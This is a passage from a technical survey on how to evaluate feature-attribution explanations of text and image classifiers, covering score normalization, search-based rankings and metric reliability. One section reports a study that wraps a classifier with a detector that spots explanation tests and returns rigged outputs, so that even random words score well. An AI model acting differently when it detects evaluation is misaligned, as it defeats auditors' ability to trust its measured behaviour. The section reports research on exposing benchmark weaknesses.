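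| Dataset (longer texts) | Models: Comp | Models: Suff | Explainers: Comp | Explainers: Suff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization often changed the ranking of the models, most of all for comprehensiveness on AG-News, but mostly preserved the ranking of the explainers. For sufficiency on SNLI, however, it changed the order of the explainers but not of the models. The figures for models come from few comparisons, because only three of the 12 models were trained on AG-News and three on SNLI.

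Normalization can't reorder explainers on a single input and a single model, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. The small changes in the table must come from averaging over inputs. Suppose the attainable scores run from 0 to 0.80 on one text and from 0 to 0.10 on another. One explainer scores 0.60 and 0.02, and a second scores 0.52 and 0.09. The first has a slightly higher raw average, 0.31 compared with 0.305, but after normalization the averages are about 0.48 and 0.78, so the second is far ahead.

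Normalization thus gives much more weight to texts where the order of removal hardly matters, and small differences on those texts may be noise. If the order doesn't matter at all, as in a model with 16 equally important features, the highest and lowest scores are the same and the formula divides by zero. Edin and colleagues recommend skipping normalization when comparing explainers on one model, but say they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

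Their advice to normalize before comparing models also covers models that differ only in random seed. The experiments don't test that case directly, because the 12 models differ in design or training data. The fluctuations during RoBERTa's training make it plausible that seeds matter.

Normalization had less effect on long texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that models use only a few words of a long text, so most removals don't change the output. In the extreme case, a model uses only one word out of N, and its output falls to zero when that word is removed. Its highest possible average score is then 1 and its lowest is 1/N. For a 100-word text these are 1.00 and 0.01, so rescaling barely changes the scores.

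### Correcting for a default answer

A much cheaper normalization came earlier. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton and colleagues noticed that many models have a default answer, which they give even for an empty input. They measured how much the full input adds to this default and called it the null difference:

Null = f(x) − f(nothing kept)

They treat a negative null difference as zero. With both scores defined as losses, their normalized versions are:

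NormSuff = 1 − Suff_k / Null

NormSens = Sens_k / Null

Both scores range from 0 to 1 after clipping, and higher is better. The correction requires one extra run of the model on an empty input, while a beam search requires tens of thousands of runs.

The Wikipedia comments show why normalization is needed. Annotators highlighted personal attacks, so they highlighted nothing in a harmless comment like "makes sense . have a good one ." The model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so removing every word lowered its confidence by only 0.029, and the empty selection looked almost perfectly sufficient. After normalization, its sufficiency is 0, the worst possible score. Across the dataset, the words marked in harmless comments were hardly more informative than no words at all.

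In FEVER, a dataset of claims that a Wikipedia passage either supports or refutes, removing the marked evidence seemed to hurt "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions. Most of this gap disappeared after normalization, which suggests that the model tended to predict "supports" by default. Similar gaps in the movie reviews and MultiRC remained after normalization, so a default answer can't explain them.

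However, this method fixes only the endpoints of the scale. All four of Edin and colleagues' examples go from 1.0 with every feature to 0 with none, so their null differences are all 1.0. Dividing by that leaves the broad and narrow models at 0.75 and 0.90. The formula is also unstable when the null difference is tiny, because a change of 0.01 in the output can then change the score a lot.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses a still simpler version, which defines comprehensiveness as the average fall divided by f(x). This adjusts for the model's initial confidence, but not for its default answer or how it combines features.

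Researchers still compare raw scores. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models. These layers let a model combine information from different words. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on normalized AOPC, scored LIME and SHAP before and after the removal and concluded that this kind of pruning can make explanations less faithful. The researchers acknowledge that pruning may lower a model's confidence, which tends to lower both scores.

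In their tests on BoolQ's yes/no questions, removing 16 layers from the Mistral model lowered LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.344 to −0.003, while its sufficiency improved from 0.145 to 0.053. Accuracy dropped from 84% to 50%, about what guessing would give. The likeliest explanation is that the pruned model's confidence hardly depended on the words any more, so it changed little whichever words were removed. The fall in comprehensiveness therefore may not mean that LIME had failed.

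The results for another model, Qwen-3 8B, are harder to explain this way. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.603 to 0.396, and its sufficiency worsened, rising from 0.211 to 0.323. A smaller range alone would have shrunk both numbers. LIME's rankings may have worsened, or the pruned model may combine words differently. Normalized scores would help narrow this down.

### What rescaling leaves unsolved

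Large differences between models remain after normalization. On the longer Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues got the best results from DecompX, an explainer that tracks each word's contribution through every layer of the network. Its normalized comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB reviews. All eight explainers did worse on the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that explainers assume features act independently and that this assumption fits some models better than others, but they did not test this by examining the models' internal workings.

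The four-feature examples support this idea. The exact Shapley values are 0.35 for A and B and 0.15 for C and D in both the "or" model and the "and" model, so SHAP would rank the features the same way for both. The normalized sensitivity of that ranking is 1.00 for the "or" model and (0.85 − 0.65)/(0.925 − 0.65) = 0.73 for the "and" model. SHAP made no calculation error in either case, but a different order scores higher on the "and" model because removing one feature from each pair reduces its output fastest.

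Sufficiency is better when a ranking keeps the pairs of the "and" model together, because one feature of a pair contributes nothing without the other. So no single ranking for this model can be perfect on both scores, even after normalization, whereas an additive model always has one that is. A normalized score below the optimum can therefore mean either that the explainer made a mistake or that it gave a reasonable ranking for a model on which the two scores have different best rankings.

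One number per feature can't describe an interaction between features, which is also why sensitivity-n is impossible to satisfy for some models. In the three-feature "or" model, adding A, B or both raises the output by 0.80. Whatever values A and B are given, the errors for these three cases add up to at least 0.80. The same is true of the "and" model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves limits of this kind for models that give each feature its own contribution and add them up. The smallest possible total error, computed for functions with interacting features, grew exponentially with the number of features. But this total adds up the errors on every subset of features, and the number of subsets also grows exponentially, so the error per subset need not grow.

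They also prove that giving values to groups of features can eliminate the error. The "and" model needs only a value of 0.80 for the group AB, counted only when both features are present. The "or" model needs 0.80 for A, 0.80 for B and −0.80 for AB. Such an explanation describes the model exactly, but it is no longer a ranking of single features, so a tester would have to decide how to turn the groups into an order of removal.

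### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that might seem to make testing rankings pointless. It applies to explainers whose feature values must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. For a model without interactions between features, each feature's value must also depend only on that feature's part of the model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

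The theorem concerns someone who uses only these values to infer how the output responds to small changes in a feature, for example whether a slightly higher income would help a loan applicant. For any two possible responses, the chances of recognizing each one when it is the true one add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than tossing a coin.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. In the first model, the output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input and keeps rising. In the second, it rises from 0 to 1.5 halfway, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling. The feature's attributed value is 1 − 0 = 1 in both models, but increasing the feature further raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

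The result assumes that the model could have many different shapes away from the input, as neural networks can, so it does not hold for linear models. It also does not apply to plain gradients when the changes are very small, because a gradient measures the slope at the input itself. This fits the earlier finding that plain gradients did well on minimum-perturbation sensitivity.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

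None of this shows that sufficiency and sensitivity are invalid. Both are measured by running the model with features replaced entirely, not changed slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same approach, defining the question precisely and querying the model as often as necessary. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of models sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, without false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the pixels do.

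Edin and colleagues cite the theorems to support their suggestion about independent features, but the theorems don't explain why explainers did worse on RoBERTa than on BERT. The theorems do limit what we can conclude from a good score. Even if removing the features that SHAP ranks highest reverses a loan decision, the applicant can't learn from the ranking whether a slightly higher income would help. To find out, the lender has to change the income and run the model again.

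## Why not simply search for the ranking with the best score?

A search can find rankings that score better than those of LIME, SHAP and other common explainers, sometimes in less time. But a better score doesn't always mean a more faithful ranking. A search can find fragments of an input that the model happens to react to strongly, and changing how features are removed can change which explainer scores best. Whether to trust a ranking found by search depends on whether we treat the score as the definition of importance or only as a sign of it.

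### Nothing is hidden from the explainer

A classifier can't search for perfect accuracy on a test set, because the tester keeps the correct labels from it. Zhou and Shah point out that sufficiency and sensitivity have no such secret. Anyone with the model and the input can compute both scores for any ranking, so an explainer can try out rankings before choosing one. They call this property solvability. If m is a metric for which higher is better, an explanation e* solves m for the input x when

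m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible explanation e

One of the simpler tests checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. Occlusion ranks first the word whose removal lowers the output most, so no other explainer can do better on this test. Anyone who prefers another explainer therefore has to say what is wrong with the test. An easy objection is that removing one word can't reveal redundant words. That objection is weaker against sufficiency and sensitivity, so Zhou and Shah ask why, if these scores represent the quality of an explanation, anyone should use an explainer that doesn't maximize them.

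### Building a ranking from the top

They search for the ranking with the largest difference between sensitivity and sufficiency. The output for the full input cancels out of this difference:

Sens_k − Suff_k = f(top k kept) − f(top k removed)

The result depends only on which features are in the top k, so the search can build a ranking from the top and score it along the way. It uses a beam search like the one for finding the attainable limits in the previous section, which keeps the best few partial rankings at each step. A beam of one is enough for the four-feature model f = 0.7 × (A and B) + 0.3 × (C and D):

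1. Try each feature in first place. A and B each give 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and C and D each give 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. Keep A, which ties with B.
2. Try each remaining feature in second place. B gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and C and D give 0. Keep AB.
3. Try C and D in third place. Both give 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, so keep C and put D last.

The result, ABCD, has the best possible sufficiency but not the best sensitivity. No ranking of this model's features is best on both scores, so the search returns a compromise.

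Zhou and Shah tested the search on a RoBERTa model that classifies movie-review sentences as positive or negative. The sentences average 19 words, which can be ordered in about 120 quadrillion ways, and the search used a beam of 100:

| Explainer | Sensitivity (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Top word flips the class (higher is better) | Words removed before a flip (lower is better) |
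|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% | 72.3% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 10.5% | 54.5% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 16.9% | 39.6% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0% | 36.1% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% | 28.1% |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0% | 25.2% |

The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence and LIME took 4.75. With a beam of one, the search took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME, scoring 0.717 on sensitivity and 0.020 on sufficiency. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who judges quality by these two scores has no reason not to use the search.

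### Did the search exploit the test?

The obvious worry is that, by Goodhart's law, the score will stop being a good measure once people optimize for it. Zhou and Shah divide this worry into two. The ranking might fit the details of these particular scores and do badly on similar ones, or it might exploit the model's odd reactions to particular fragments.

For the first, they used four other metrics, two of which are the flip tests in the table. The searched ranking needed the fewest removals to flip the class and came third on flips caused by the top word, close behind occlusion and LIME. However, the count of removals uses the same sequence of shortened sentences as sensitivity, so doing well on it is weak evidence that the ranking generalizes. The third metric is the rank correlation between the explainer's values and the effect of removing each word alone. Here the search scored 0.438,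 below LIME's 0.527 but above the 0.369 of SHAP and of integrated gradients. (Occlusion scores 1 by construction.)

The fourth metric turned out to be broken. It adds words to an empty text, least important first, and checks whether the output rises steadily. The flaw would have been easy to miss without a random ranking, which scored 0.599, better than every explainer. Zhou and Shah traced the flaw to words that count against the prediction. A good ranking puts these last, so the test adds them first, and the output falls before it rises.

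To check whether the search was exploiting the model, they added random noise to each word's position in the ranking. If the search had ranked words highly because the model reacted oddly to one particular fragment, a slight reordering should ruin the score. The searched ranking's sensitivity fell slightly faster than the other explainers', but it was still the highest at the strongest noise level, when many words had changed places. They also compared each explainer's values with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is. The search agreed with the ratings better than any explainer except LIME. That comparison assumes that the classifier relies on the same words as people do, which removal tests were meant to avoid assuming.

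Zhou and Shah say that their findings "largely dispel every concern". For these short sentences and this model, the results make gross overfitting unlikely. But the noise test and the four other metrics all delete words, as the search did. They therefore can't rule out that the search fitted the model's outputs for texts with deleted words, which may differ from those for ordinary sentences. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that deletion can produce out-of-distribution inputs, and leave the choice of a better method to others.

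### One thousand random guesses

Hase and colleagues found that even a very crude search does well. Their random search keeps the best of 1,000 random sets of words, whereas the random ranking in the table above is a single random try. They compared this search with other methods on five text datasets, allowing each method the same amount of computation, typically 1,000 forward or backward passes through the model. On each dataset they tested both ordinary BERT models and models also trained on texts with random gaps, which makes ten comparisons.

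On sufficiency, random search beat LIME in nine of the ten comparisons. The widest gap was on the ordinary SNLI models, where random search scored −1.54 percentage points and LIME scored 20.00. The narrowest gap was 0.07 points. On sensitivity, LIME beat random search in seven of the ten.

Guessing works well partly because short texts don't offer many choices. A text of 16 tokens has 16 possible selections of one token, 120 of two, 1,820 of four and 12,870 of eight, so 1,000 guesses go a long way. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten tokens from a text of 100. For such texts, Hase and colleagues developed parallel local search, which improves its guesses gradually:

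1. Choose ten random sets of k tokens to keep, and give each a budget of 100 runs of the model.
2. In each set, swap one kept token for one removed token, skipping any combination already tried.
3. Accept the swap only if the score improves.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, and return the best set found.

The search optimizes sensitivity by looking for the set of features whose removal lowers the probability most. This search was the only method that consistently beat random search. It had the best sufficiency in all ten comparisons and the best sensitivity in nine.

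This method searches separately at each cut-off, though, so it does not produce a ranking. A token in the best 5% may be missing from the best 10%. A single ranking has to keep the same order at every cut-off, so it can't always match those scores. Finding the best set at each cut-off is therefore a slightly different task from LIME's, which is to rank the tokens.

### Why unfamiliar inputs help the search

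Hase and colleagues think that unfamiliar texts make it easier to find words that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. To see how this could work, suppose a model's output for altered texts varies randomly around a sensible value, with a standard deviation of 0.05, for reasons unrelated to the words that remain. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 guesses will on average be about 0.16 better than the sensible value. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the gain doubles to 0.32. A search benefits from any such erratic behavior, whereas an explainer that doesn't use the score benefits only by luck.

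Their results support this explanation for sensitivity, where the best scores found were lower on all five datasets for models trained with gaps. For sufficiency, it fits only one dataset clearly:

| Best sufficiency found (lower is better) | Ordinary models | Models trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.65 | 14.16 |
| BoolQ | −1.17 | −3.52 |
| FEVER | −2.04 | −3.66 |
| MultiRC | −10.17 | −9.77 |
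| Evidence Inference | −20.76 | −20.33 |

On Evidence Inference, a collection of questions about clinical-trial reports, making the model familiar with the gaps left by removed features hardly changed the result, so something else must explain most of that large negative score.

### More confident with less text

A sufficiency of −20.76 points means that the probability the model gave its answer was on average 0.21 higher with only the selected fragments as input than with the full report. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.70 on the full report, 0.70 on one fragment alone, and 0.95 on another fragment alone. The first fragment reproduces the model's output exactly and has a sufficiency of 0. The second has a sufficiency of −0.25, which is the better score if lower is better.

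A correct ranking can get a negative score. For example, an additive model may have four features that support the prediction and one that lowers it by 0.30. A correct ranking puts the four supporting features first, and keeping only those gives a sufficiency of −0.30. A long trial report may well contain passages that point towards a different answer, and leaving them out should make the model more confident. That would also explain why the negative scores remained after training with gaps.

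Whether a negative score is a success depends on the question. A fragment that leaves out the counterevidence is a good answer for someone who wants to know what supports the prediction. Someone who wants a fragment that stands in for the whole input should penalize a rise in confidence as much as a fall. That rule would change the comparison considerably. On the ordinary Evidence Inference models, parallel local search had the lowest average, and LIME scored −16.07. Integrated gradients did far worse by the usual rule, but its average of 1.22 was the closest to 0. We can't tell whether it would also be closest on individual reports, because rises and falls cancel in an average.

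A model's confidence can also rise when the remaining text makes no sense to a person. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed an unimportant word as long as the model kept its prediction, using beam search to make the remaining text as short as possible. One reading-comprehension model received a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When they cut the question to the single word "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

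On this dataset, the human score fell from 80.58 to 31.72 when people saw the shortened questions, although the model's answers stayed the same by design. When Feng and colleagues asked people to choose between the shortened questions and versions with randomly removed words, they chose each about equally often. The researchers attribute the model's behavior to overconfidence, because it had not been trained to have low confidence on meaningless input. When they trained it to be less confident on shortened questions, the average length of those questions rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on complete questions.

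Still, the example doesn't show that the model based its answer on "did". Only the question was shortened, so the model could read the whole paragraph. It may have been able to answer without any question, as the RACE model often could. To find out what "did" contributes, one would have to compare the model's output when the question is "did" with its output when the question is empty.

Images show a similar effect. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each image, they kept the 5% of pixels that best preserved a network's confidence and replaced the rest with an average value. Three networks were slightly more confident on the remaining dots than on the full pictures, by 0.035, 0.016 and 0.012 on average. They were also about as accurate,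 although people couldn't make out anything meaningful in the dots.

The selected pixels worked well only for the network used to choose them. One network classified images reduced to its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but another copy of the same design managed only 25.8% on them. When Carter and colleagues trained new networks on such pixels alone, however, these networks lost little accuracy on pixels selected from new images. They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that a model can learn instead of recognizing objects. Some of that accuracy could also come from the positions of the remaining pixels. The original network's predicted class guided the selection, so these positions may themselves reveal the class, like the blacked-out shapes in retraining tests.

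In both studies the fragments were enough for the model to keep its prediction, so their good sufficiency scores are correct. But many other fragments may be enough too, and the score doesn't show which of them the model relied on when given the complete input. Searching for a ranking that scores well on both sufficiency and sensitivity gives some protection, because a meaningless word that preserves the prediction on its own gets a poor sensitivity score if removing it from the full question changes nothing.

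### Changing the winner without changing the rankings

Ju and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to removal tests. A test that deletes words and records the fall in probability assigns importance to those words, so it is itself an explainer. If it deletes only one word, it is occlusion (leave-one-out). In their view, such a test measures how closely one explainer resembles another rather than faithfulness.

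To demonstrate this, they compared leave-one-out with two other explainers on a BERT sentiment classifier. Marg replaces each word with likely alternatives from a language model and averages the predictions. HEDGE divides the text into spans and judges a span by replacing all the other words with padding, a token that normally just fills empty space. Ju and colleagues then altered 20% of the words in three ways, each close to the way one of the explainers works:

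| Test (higher is better) | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the important words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Put padding in place of the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each explainer scored best on the test that resembled it. The same explainers scored best when Ju and colleagues measured the area under the curve instead of the average fall. They conclude that nobody should use such tests to compare explainers, since no one can show that any particular way of altering words is the faithful one.

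The experiment shows that a researcher could choose a test to suit a favored explainer, but not that a high score reflects only how closely the explainer resembles the test. Marg's win over leave-one-out was narrow, 0.391 to 0.378. HEDGE won only when the test changed the unimportant words instead of the important ones, which makes that test closer to sufficiency than to sensitivity. A ranking can do well on one and badly on the other without any manipulation, as the "and" and "or" models showed. In Zhou and Shah's comparison, occlusion and the test both deleted words, yet occlusion came fourth of the five standard explainers on sensitivity, so sharing the test's method of removal isn't enough to win.

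It is also possible to keep both the rankings and the test, and change the model. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, wrapped a classifier in a program that recognizes when someone is testing an explanation. They trained a detector to distinguish complete texts, texts that contain only the top 10% of the words, and texts without those words. The wrapped model handles the three cases differently:

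1. For a complete text, it returns the original classifier's output.
2. For the top words alone, it gives the predicted class a probability of 1.
3. For a text without the top words, it gives that class a probability of 0.

If the detector makes no mistakes, both scores reach the best values they can have for the given confidence on the full text. On a dataset of movie reviews, sensitivity for attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's predictions on complete reviews stayed the same. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 on the original model. (Hsia and colleagues report exactly the same figures for random words on BoolQ, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.)

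This trick requires someone to build a detector for each explainer, so it does not undermine a comparison of two rankings on the same model if that model was built without one. It matters when the company that supplies the model also reports the scores. An auditor could not conclude that an explanation was good from ordinary predictions and a high sensitivity, because Hsia and colleagues obtained both with random words.

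### Explainers trained on the test

Searching takes time for every input, so several recent methods instead train a neural network to produce high-scoring rankings directly. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) starts with explanations from up to 14 existing methods, scores them on ten faithfulness metrics, and discards any that do badly on one of them. A network learns to imitate the remaining explanations. It also learns to give each set of features a total value that matches the effect of removing that set. Guo and colleagues compared it with existing explainers on 12 tasks with images, text and tables, using the same ten metrics. It had the best average rank on ten tasks and tied for the best on the other two.

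They treat the optimum of their training objective as a stand-in for the missing ground truth, and prove that it would be best on all ten metrics. But the proof assumes that a single set of values can put all possible removals in the right order, which is false for the "and" model used earlier. Removing B alone lowers the output by 0.7 and removing C alone lowers it by 0.3, so B needs a higher value than C. But removing A and B together lowers it by 0.7, and removing A and C together lowers it by 1.0, so C needs a higher value than B. No values satisfy both conditions, so the supposed ground truth does not exist for this model.

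Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) argue in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that if the areas under the insertion and deletion curves measure something desirable, then optimizing them directly is a principled way to get good explanations. Their network, Ra-NEM, learns to rank the pixels of an image so that the top k preserve the prediction, with a new random k each time. To avoid fitting the network to one kind of replacement, they alternate between zeros, blurring and random noise during training.

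Møller and colleagues measured faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area, averaged over four image classifiers. Ra-NEM scored 0.494, and the next-best method scored 0.455, although its average covered only three of the classifiers. On VGG16, however, Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE, which isn't trained on these curves. They suspect this is because Ra-NEM only predicts a ranking for a new image and doesn't check it against the model's output, so it sometimes highlights the wrong area.

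Ra-NEM also beat RISE and integrated gradients under each of three replacement values on one classifier, and it needed to remove the smallest share of the image to change the predicted class. These checks help answer Ju and colleagues' objection, since Ra-NEM's lead didn't depend on a single replacement value. But all three replacements, including random noise, were also used in training, and the class-change test also removes pixels.

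*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) takes the danger of exploiting the test seriously. It warns that an explainer trained to rank individual pixels could learn to use fine-grained artifacts that target the weaknesses of a particular network. Its method, AHA, therefore ranks larger regions during training, varies their size and position, and penalizes isolated peaks in the heat map. Schinagl and colleagues compared it on a vision transformer with MDA, an earlier method that searches for the best order of patches in each image, and with TIS, which removes sets of patches but doesn't optimize these curves:

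| Method | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.496 | 11.2% |
| MDA | 0.456 | 48.7% |
| AHA | 0.473 | 15.9% |
| AHA, adjusted on each test image | 0.527 | 12.5% |

The average drop is the percentage by which the model's score falls when each pixel is dimmed according to its importance. MDA did fairly well on the curves it optimizes but badly on the average drop, as one would expect if it had overfit to the curves. The difference could also arise because the average drop uses the actual values in the heat map, while the curves use only their order. AHA did much better, but it beat TIS on the curves only after three further training steps on each test image, and TIS still had the lowest average drop.

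The wins show that a network can learn to predict high-scoring rankings for inputs it hasn't seen. This is useful because Ra-NEM needs about 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE needs almost 13. But the wins are much weaker evidence of faithfulness. Schinagl and colleagues themselves describe the deletion and insertion scores as proxies with known shortcomings. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) gives a general reason for caution. Even if researchers show that a score tracks explanation quality for existing systems, the link can weaken when later systems are built mainly to raise the score, because they may no longer resemble the systems on which it was validated. A trained explainer therefore needs evidence from tests that were not part of its training.

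### If the score is the definition

Zhou and Shah reply to much of this by arguing that there is no firm line between an explainer and a test. A test defines an explainer, the one that finds the best-scoring explanation. Any explainer can also serve as a test, for example by measuring how far other explanations are from its own. By that measure, LIME would always win a test based on LIME. They call this the definition-evaluation duality, and they accept Ju and colleagues' premise but not their conclusion. If every test is also an explainer, the useful question is which notion of importance suits a given purpose.

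If importance means the effect of deleting words from the model's input, averaged over all cut-offs, then searching for the ranking with the best score isn't cheating, because that ranking is correct by definition. The definition is precise, and other people can check it. But the result then describes how the model reacts to texts with deleted words. Hase and colleagues are comfortable with optimizing the scores only for models trained on such texts, because those models have learned how to respond to them. Some of an ordinary model's reactions to these texts may have little to do with how it handles complete ones.

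A score that defines importance also can't be evidence that the definition is good. Testing the definition requires something the explainer can't look up, such as features planted in the data so that their importance is known in advance. Zhou and Shah also recommend testing for demonstrable utility, which means checking whether people who have the explanation do measurably better at a practical task than people who don't. The task could be finding a misleading pattern during development, auditing a model for fairness, or making decisions with the model's help. They acknowledge that recent studies cast doubt on whether explanations help with any of these.

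An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's explainer, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would pass a test of usefulness. The risk of being misled is smaller when people can check the explanation as part of the task. For example, if a ranking leads a developer to suspect that a newsgroup classifier relies on message headers, the developer can remove the headers from the training data, retrain the classifier and see whether it is still as accurate.

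## Do the scores agree with each other and with known answers?

The scores agree with each other and with known answers only to some extent. On images, a removal score often ranks explainers differently from one image to the next, and different scores can disagree about which explainer is better. On text, a real explainer's ranking gets better sufficiency and sensitivity scores than a random ranking about three times out of four. When researchers train a model to depend on words they have planted, the best-scoring rankings reliably find a single planted word but often miss parts of longer clues.

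### Consistent verdicts and correct verdicts

A score is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A score that always ranked explainers alphabetically would be reliable but not valid. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) takes this distinction from psychological testing, where reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

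A tester can check reliability without knowing how the model works, by comparing the scores with one another. Validity is harder to check. One approach uses pairs of rankings in which one is almost certainly better. Another trains a model so that the tester knows which features it must use.

### Images as raters

If the model and the explainers are deterministic, repeating a test on the same image is pointless because the score will always be the same. Tomsett and colleagues therefore checked whether a score puts explainers in the same order on different images, treating each image as a rater that ranks the explainers.

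Their model was a convolutional network that classified 86% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. They compared four explainers, including plain gradients and a version of SHAP, along with an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the model. They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each of the 10,000 test images. Removing the most important pixels first measures average sensitivity, while removing the least important first amounts to sufficiency with at least 90% of the pixels kept. They also calculated the correlation between the pixels' importance values and the effect of removing each pixel alone.

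To measure agreement between images, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between raters, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same order of explainers and about 0 if the orders are random. Suppose explainer A beats explainer B on 80% of a large set of images. Two images picked at random then have different winners with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, compared with 0.50 if the winners were random, so alpha is 1 − 0.32/0.50 = 0.36.

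These are the values after 100 removals, or for 100 single pixels in the last row:

| Score | Mean color, with edge detector | Mean color, without | Random colors, with edge detector | Random colors, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least important first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest value was 0.48, partly because the edge detector ranked near the bottom on most images. Tomsett and colleagues note that people often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses Krippendorff's own similar criteria, under which values of 0.80 or more are reliable and values below 0.67 are unreliable.

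These cut-offs are strict for this purpose. With only two explainers, an alpha of 0.48 would mean that the same one won on about 85% of the images, and 0.65 would mean about 90%. The cut-offs come from studies where people label the same material and any disagreement is a mistake. Here, one explainer may be better on some images and worse on others, and if so, a valid score should rank them differently from image to image.

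A low alpha is a bigger problem when explaining a single image than when comparing averages. Over 10,000 images, the average scores had very narrow confidence intervals, so there was little doubt about which explainer scored best on average for this model. But a radiologist with one scan can't assume that the same explainer gives the best explanation of that scan.

Removing more pixels made the order more consistent. With the mean color and the edge detector included, alpha rose from 0.29 after 20 removals to 0.48 after 100. Removing only a few pixels changes the output little, so chance can easily decide the order. Removing more reduces this problem but produces less familiar images.

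### What later studies found

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) repeated the alpha test with 14 explainers, eight datasets and a wider range of metrics. Most metrics again had low consistency. Consistency was highest on small, simple images such as handwritten digits, and no group of metrics was the most consistent on every dataset. The order of explainers also depended on the data. By most metrics, DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP, beat the related method DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet photographs but lost on most images of digits.

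*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) also adopts the alpha test and proposes raising the result by changing how the model is trained. If that works, some of the inconsistency comes from the model, not the score.

The tabular study by Pereira and colleagues doesn't report alpha, so it can't confirm these results directly, but it points to a related problem. On 32 datasets, they scored LIME, SHAP and feature ablation (occlusion for tables) by removing features in order of importance and measuring the output that remained. Among models with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 70–75%, LIME averaged 0.495 on correctly classified rows, SHAP 0.500 and feature ablation 0.488, where lower is better. LIME's scores in that group ranged from 0.337 to 0.593, so scores varied far more between datasets and models than between explainers.

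Either the three explainers were about equally good or the score couldn't measure the difference. A random ranking would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the benchmark did not include one. Another metric in the study, similar to the single-pixel correlation, separated the explainers and gave feature ablation nearly perfect results. Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation did so well because it changes features in a similar way to the metric.

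### When two scores disagree

In one example from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four explainers to rank the words in "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", then scored the rankings. LIME was the best by the share of words removed before the predicted class changed, and the worst by sufficiency. The opposite was true of occlusion.

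Tomsett and colleagues found a similar reversal in the averages. SHAP and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, did best when the most important pixels were removed first. The edge detector and an explainer that produces similar maps did best when the least important were removed first. Both give low importance to large areas of solid color, where replacing a few pixels with the mean color destroys little information. A method that ignores the model can therefore get the best score, which is direct evidence that this version of the test is invalid.

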